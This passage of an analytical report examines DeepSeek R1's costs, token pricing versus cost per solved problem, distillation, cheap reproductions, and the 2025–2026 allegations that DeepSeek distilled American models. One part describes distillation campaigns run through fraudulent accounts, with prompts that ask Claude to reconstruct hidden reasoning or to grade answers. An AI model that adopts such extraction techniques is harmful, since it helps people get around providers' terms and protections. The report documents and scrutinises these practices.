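Amodei wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before his essay, at a cost of "a few $10M's". On the usual trend, he argued, a model of the same quality should by then have cost three to four times less to train. V3 was not quite as good, and he estimated that the gap was worth a factor of two in training cost, which he called generous to DeepSeek. A cost about eight times lower would therefore have been normal, and he concluded that V3 was "on-trend at best".

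If "a few" tens of millions means $30 million, V3 was 5.4 times cheaper. That is less than eight, which supports Amodei, but more than three or four, so the conclusion depends on his factor of two for quality, which he did not derive from any measurement. He wrote that Claude was much better than V3 at programming for real projects. However, V3 scored far higher than Claude on competition mathematics. A reader who considers the two models equally good could reasonably conclude that DeepSeek was somewhat ahead of the trend.

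Amodei had a stake in the question. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and his essay argued for stricter controls on chip exports to China, which would be harder to justify if DeepSeek had shown that chips hardly mattered. But Epoch AI, which does not sell models, reached a similar view from the technical details, and thought DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American companies in efficiency. Eight months before DeepSeek published the $294,000 figure, Amodei also said that producing R1 from V3 had probably been very cheap.

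He thought DeepSeek's efficiency was real and worth copying, but unlike the investors who sold Nvidia's shares, he did not expect falling costs to reduce the demand for chips. He argued that when a given level of quality becomes cheaper, companies spend the same amount or more to train a better model.

### Prices and the cost of a solved problem

At launch, R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens and o1 cost $60. Epoch AI attributed most of this difference to profit margins. It thought DeepSeek was selling R1 for little more than it cost to run, while OpenAI charged a large markup. Patel and colleagues agreed that DeepSeek was making no money on R1 and wanted to gain market share.

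This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm, since neither company had published what a token cost it to produce. Epoch AI itself could not rule out that R1 was simply a more efficient model. According to Patel and colleagues, the attention mechanism R1 shares with V3 needs 93% less memory for the text processed so far than the standard kind, so part of the low price probably reflects a real saving. But prices don't always follow costs closely. Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) reported that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in July 2026, three weeks after launch. The cost of running the model is unlikely to have dropped that far in that time.

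Prices per token are also a poor guide to what users end up paying, because models need different numbers of tokens for the same work. A better measure is

cost per solved problem = price per token × average tokens per attempt ÷ success rate

Suppose one model costs $2 per million tokens, generates 20,000 tokens per problem and solves half of the problems. Each solved problem then costs 8 cents. A second model costs $6 per million tokens but generates 5,000 tokens per problem and solves three quarters of them, so each solved problem costs 4 cents. The second model costs half as much per solved problem, even though its token price is three times as high.

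The gap in price per token between R1 and o1 was too wide for differences in token use to close. R1 used an average of 8,793 thinking tokens on the 2024 competition problems and solved 61.8% of them, at a cost of about 2 cents per attempt and 3 cents per solved problem. With the same number of tokens, o1 would have cost 53 cents per attempt. To match R1's cost per attempt, it would have had to use only about 320 tokens, fewer than the chat model GPT-4o used on the same problems.

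The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested three DeepSeek models, including R1, against four American ones. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best, V3.1, for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the American model as GPT-5 mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI had released the month before. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, wrongly wrote that DeepSeek's models cost 35% more. The correct figure is 54%, because 1 ÷ 0.65 is 1.54.

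There are reasons to read this result cautiously. The announcement was openly political and quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates". CAISI also warned in its report that its measurements had methodological limitations. The cost finding concerns only one well-chosen American model, GPT-5 mini, which did not exist in January. It does not show that American models in general were cheaper, or that R1 had been expensive at that time.

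CAISI's next evaluation favoured DeepSeek, which makes political bias a less likely explanation. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May 2026, found that the new model cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. This time CAISI explained its method. It chose the American model for its similar performance and price, and compared the average cost of the tasks that both models solved. This keeps hard tasks that only one model can solve from distorting the average, but it also leaves out the cost of failed attempts.

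| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input, per million tokens | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Repeated input, per million tokens | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output, per million tokens | $3.48 | $4.50 |

V4 Pro's output tokens were 23% cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini's, but its cost per task ranged from 53% less to 41% more, depending on the benchmark. One reason is the length of the answers. Another is that agents send the same text to the model repeatedly during long tasks, and DeepSeek charged a fifth as much as OpenAI for repeated input but more than twice as much for new input. Nobody could have predicted which model would be cheaper from any single token price.

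Frontier companies now compete on cost per task too. SemiAnalysis argued in 2026 that this, not cost per token, determines a model's real price. OpenAI charged $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, 2.5 times as much as for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, reported on 9 September that, on its general index, Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost per task. On its index for coding agents, Astra matched Fable at about 60% of the cost, because it used fewer tokens than any other agent.

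DeepSeek was still far cheaper at the lower end. Its V4 Flash cost 28 cents for the same amount of output that cost $25 from Anthropic's Opus 4.8, according to Axios. In an Artificial Analysis chart reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison, V4 Flash cost about 3 cents per task, while the models that scored higher cost between 40 cents and $3. The saving applies only to tasks that V4 Flash can solve, because repeated attempts at other tasks add to the cost without producing a solution.

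## Training on another model's answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's developer pays for the training and perhaps for the outputs, but not for building the teacher, so a distilled model can look cheap. DeepSeek trained six small models on R1's outputs. OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models.

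The term once had a narrower meaning. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* traces it to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, in which the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. Suppose a teacher gives the next word a 70% chance of being "so", 25% of being "but" and 5% of being "then". The student's error on that word is

error = −(0.70 × log *P*(so) + 0.25 × log *P*(but) + 0.05 × log *P*(then))

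where *P* is the student's own probability. The error is smallest when the student's probabilities are also 70%, 25% and 5%. Someone who can only read the teacher's text sees a single word, perhaps "so", and the student's error is then just −log *P*(so). The student needs many such samples to learn what the full probabilities would have conveyed at once. Training on text is nevertheless what most people now mean by distillation, and it is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with a model as the author of the examples.

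Developers use the same technique whether or not they own the teacher model, but they don't always have permission to use it. They often train smaller models on the answers of their own larger ones, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes this as a routine way to make cheaper versions for customers. They can also train on the answers of another company's model if its owner allows it, as DeepSeek does with R1. Sequoia's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American company Thinking Machines later used answers from Kimi K2.5, an open model from China's Moonshot AI, to begin fine-tuning its own model. The disputes are about companies that train on a rival's outputs in violation of the rival's terms of use.

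### R1's six students

DeepSeek fine-tuned its small models on the 800,000 samples it had collected for R1. About 395,000 were on mathematics, 211,000 on programming, 178,000 on general tasks, and 10,000 each on science and logic. DeepSeek had kept only correct answers to the reasoning questions, so the small models learned to imitate the teacher model's successes rather than its average performance. DeepSeek trained each small model for two or three passes over the data, without reinforcement learning.

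The student models were existing models from Alibaba (Qwen) and Meta (Llama). The scores below come from the *DeepSeek-R1* paper and are single-attempt percentages, except for the Codeforces rating.

| Model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
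| Distilled, 7 billion | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
| Distilled, 8 billion | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1205 |
| Distilled, 14 billion | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 |
| Distilled, 32 billion | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
| Distilled, 70 billion | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1633 |
| R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2029 |
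| GPT-4o | | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 | 759 |

A model with 1.5 billion parameters beat the best closed models only in mathematics and on the Codeforces rating. DeepSeek called it remarkable that so small a model could beat them. It scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME 2024 but about half as high on LiveCodeBench, and its score on GPQA Diamond was only nine percentage points above random guessing. Fine-tuning can teach a small model to work through a problem at length, but it adds little of the scientific knowledge that GPQA requires, especially when barely 1% of the training samples are about science.

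Size also mattered less than the starting model in some comparisons. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored slightly lower on AIME than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, although the gap was less than one problem and could easily be due to chance. Going from 14 to 32 billion parameters added only three points on AIME.

### Imitation or practice

DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could do as well with reinforcement learning instead of another model's answers. It trained Qwen2.5-32B, the starting model for one of the students, this way for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science questions.

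| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, vote of 64 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 60.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The distilled model scored higher on every test than the model trained with reinforcement learning, and its single-attempt score on AIME beat the other model's majority-vote score. The reinforcement learning run generated 512 answers per step, more than five million in total, while distillation reused 800,000 existing answers. A faulty training recipe probably doesn't explain the gap in scores, because DAPO, an improved reinforcement learning method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, later reached only 50% on AIME 2024 from the same base model.

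The comparison, however, leaves out the cost of training the teacher. R1 is about 20 times larger than the student, and DeepSeek had to train it by reinforcement learning before anyone could train a smaller model on its answers. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is the economical choice for small models, but that going beyond existing abilities may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. It also expected reinforcement learning to improve its distilled models substantially, and later projects such as Skywork-OR1 achieved such gains.

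### The cheap reproductions

In early 2025 several groups announced reasoning models that had cost a few hundred dollars or less. The NovaSky team at the University of California, Berkeley, released Sky-T1, a model intended to match o1-preview, ten days before R1 came out. The team used QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's open reasoning model, to answer mathematics, programming and science questions, and fine-tuned a Qwen chat model on about 17,000 of the answers. Training took 19 hours on eight H100 chips.

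In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same Qwen model on only 1,000 examples, with reasoning written by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. When the model began to end its reasoning early, they added the word "Wait" to its chain of thought so that it would continue. This raised its AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%, a gain of two problems.

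TinyZero, by Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley, trained small Qwen base models with reinforcement learning instead of another model's answers. The task was Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 3, 5 and 9 can make 24 as 3 × 5 + 9. A model with 3 billion parameters learned to try combinations and check them. TinyZero reproduced R1-Zero's method on this one narrow task, but it did not reproduce R1's general performance.

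Hugging Face started Open-R1 a week after R1's release to rebuild the parts DeepSeek had not published, including the training data and code. It trained OpenR1-Distill-7B, released in May 2025, on 350,000 of R1's answers. The model scored 52.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 51.3% for DeepSeek's own distilled 7-billion-parameter model in the same test. Open-R1 had thus successfully reproduced the distillation step.

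| Project | Starting model | Training data | Teacher | Reported cost | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 17,000 answers | QwQ-32B-Preview | About $450 | 43.3% |
| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 answers | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Under $50 | 56.7% |
| TinyZero | Qwen2.5-3B | Countdown puzzles | None | Under $30 | Not tested |
| OpenR1-Distill-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 350,000 answers | R1 | None published | 52.7% |

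The prices cover only computing time for the last stage of training. For s1, that stage took 16 chips 26 minutes, or about seven GPU hours, which would cost $14 at DeepSeek's rate of $2 per hour. The largest cost these prices leave out is training the starting model. Alibaba reported training the Qwen2.5 series on up to 18 trillion tokens. If the 32-billion-parameter version, which s1 started from, was trained on all of them, the formula from the previous section gives about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 needed. At DeepSeek's efficiency and rental price, that would have cost nearly $6 million.

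The prices also leave out the teacher model, and generating its answers alone can cost more than training the student. For its first mathematics dataset, Hugging Face generated about 800,000 answers with R1 at roughly 25 per GPU hour. That took about 32,000 GPU hours, or $64,000 at $2 per hour. Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,000 questions with Gemini's reasoning before choosing their 1,000. Without the "Wait" method, training on the chosen questions gave an AIME score of 50.0%, compared with 36.7% for 1,000 picked at random. The difference is four problems on a 30-problem test, so much of it may be due to chance, but the careful selection was still part of the work.

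These projects still showed that a capable base model needs only a small number of long worked solutions to start reasoning at length. Epoch AI drew the same conclusion from R1's fine-tuning stage, and thought it explained why OpenAI might want to keep its models' chains of thought secret. It also thought that most of the difficulty in building R1 was in developing a good, cheap base model. The cheap projects didn't have to develop one because Alibaba had given its models away.

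### Whether R1 learned from OpenAI's models

In late January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. It said in a statement that it was "reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models". Bloomberg reported that in autumn 2024 Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people they believed had links to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. OpenAI published none of the evidence, so outsiders could not tell what the data were or whether DeepSeek had used them for R1.

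DeepSeek replied in the peer-reviewed version of its paper and in letters to the referees. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company added no synthetic data to the web pages and e-books used to train the base model. Some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and the base model may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek's statement that it "did not intentionally include" OpenAI's output refers specifically to the cooldown phase, the last part of the base model's training.

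Scientific American reported that DeepSeek told the referees in its letters that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. For the general part of R1's fine-tuning data, DeepSeek reused answers from its V3 project. According to the V3 report, an older DeepSeek model wrote the non-reasoning answers and people checked them. By DeepSeek's published account, then, output from OpenAI's models could have reached R1 only through text on the web.

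Outside researchers found this credible but could not confirm it, since DeepSeek has not released the training data. Huan Sun of Ohio State University called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, the reviewer from Hugging Face, could not completely rule out that DeepSeek had trained R1 on OpenAI's examples, but he thought other laboratories' replications showed that DeepSeek's recipe was probably good enough without them.

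Two facts support DeepSeek. The base model's training text ends in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1-preview, so the OpenAI answers in it came from chat models. OpenAI also hid o1's raw chain of thought, so a company that collected o1's answers would have obtained conclusions and short summaries, not the thousands of tokens of reasoning that R1 learned to write. These facts do not rule out every kind of distillation, because DeepSeek could still have used o1's answers to check solutions or asked a chat model to write out plausible reasoning.

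The web pages matter because reinforcement learning depends on the base model's early successes, as Subbarao Kambhampati, another reviewer of the paper, told Science News. If some of V3-Base's successes came from training on answers from OpenAI's models, then R1's performance depended partly on those models, even if DeepSeek's account is entirely accurate. Any developer who trained a model on the web as it was in 2024 would have had the same advantage.

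### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House committee on competition with China. As its main evidence, quoted in The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, OpenAI said it had observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees reaching its models through third-party services that hid where the requests came from. It also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models automatically. DeepSeek and High-Flyer did not immediately respond to Reuters.

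The memo mainly concerned newer models. The Taipei Times (2026), carrying Bloomberg's report, described the alleged purpose as training "the next generation" of R1.

Anthropic made its own accusation eleven days later, against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and a third Chinese company, MiniMax. It counted over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed just over 150,000 of these exchanges, or about 1%, to DeepSeek, based on shared payment methods, coordinated timing and request data that it traced to particular DeepSeek researchers. Some prompts asked Claude to imagine and write out the step-by-step reasoning behind a finished answer, which would produce training data for a reasoning model even when the original reasoning is hidden. Others asked Claude to grade answers, as a reward model does.

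This is more specific than anything OpenAI published in 2025, but Anthropic did not date DeepSeek's exchanges or name the DeepSeek model they were for. Anthropic again had a stake in the question, since it argues in its post that distillation strengthens the case for export controls.

Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute went beyond this evidence in April 2026, when he told the House committee as fact that DeepSeek had created R1 through a distillation attack. He added in his written testimony that DeepSeek's paper describes the use of external data. But the paper does not describe training on answers from an American company's model, apart from those already on the web.

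In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek of distilling American models to train R1 itself. Their joint advisory (2026) lists 12 models that DeepSeek allegedly used for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. At least eight of the 12 came out after R1, including Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Three of the 12 (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) came out in August and September 2025, after the stated period. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released during 2025, but the advisory does not distinguish them from the originals.

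Of the models on the list, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were certainly available before R1's release, and o1 does not appear. The skills that DeepSeek allegedly extracted include legal tasks, creative writing and the use of chain-of-thought drafts in writing, but not mathematics, which the agencies do mention in their account of Moonshot AI. If the list is right, it is more relevant to R1's general abilities than to its AIME score. In the section on DeepSeek, the agencies do not link any particular data to the January model, though they may well have evidence they cannot publish.

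China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The article also reports that Anthropic attributed more than 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in 14 days of July 2026, 80 times the number in Anthropic's February post. This may be good evidence about how DeepSeek develops its current models, but it is not evidence about a model from 18 months earlier.

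### If the allegation were true

Even if R1 had learned from another model's answers, its benchmark scores would stand, because they measure what the model does. A distilled model may, however, be weaker outside the areas its training data covered, as DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student was. White House adviser Michael Kratsios warned in an April 2026 memo that distilled products could appear comparable "on select benchmarks", according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. R1 trailed o1 on factual questions, but so would a model that had learned on its own with rewards mostly for mathematics and programming.

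The cost claim would be weakened more, mainly because it leaves out the cost of developing o1, which no customer pays in full. The US agencies called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data, but that cost would have been much smaller. As an upper-end example, suppose DeepSeek had bought all the reasoning in R1's 800,000 samples from o1. That reasoning contains about 4.1 billion tokens, which would have cost about $240,000 at o1's price of $60 per million. This is about 4% of the $5.9 million for V3 and R1 together, although discarded answers would have added to it.

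If DeepSeek trained on another model's answers, its figures could still be correct as final-run costs, but they would no longer show that a company could build such a model cheaply on its own. That might be worse news for OpenAI's investors than an independent breakthrough, since a rival could cheaply copy each expensive model soon after its release. It would be more reassuring for Nvidia's investors, because somebody would still have to buy the chips to train the original model.

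Sources disagree about how much a developer gains from training on a stronger model's answers. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that these answers give a model an efficient start in reasoning but are far from the main cause of Chinese companies' progress, which would not slow much without them. The US agencies call distillation the core of those companies' strategy, but neither position establishes how R1 was made.

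The scientific claim about reinforcement learning depends least on whether the allegation is true. The method also worked on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before o1, when there was no reasoning model to copy from. This shows that reinforcement learning can work without a teacher model, though it does not prove that DeepSeek trained R1 that way.
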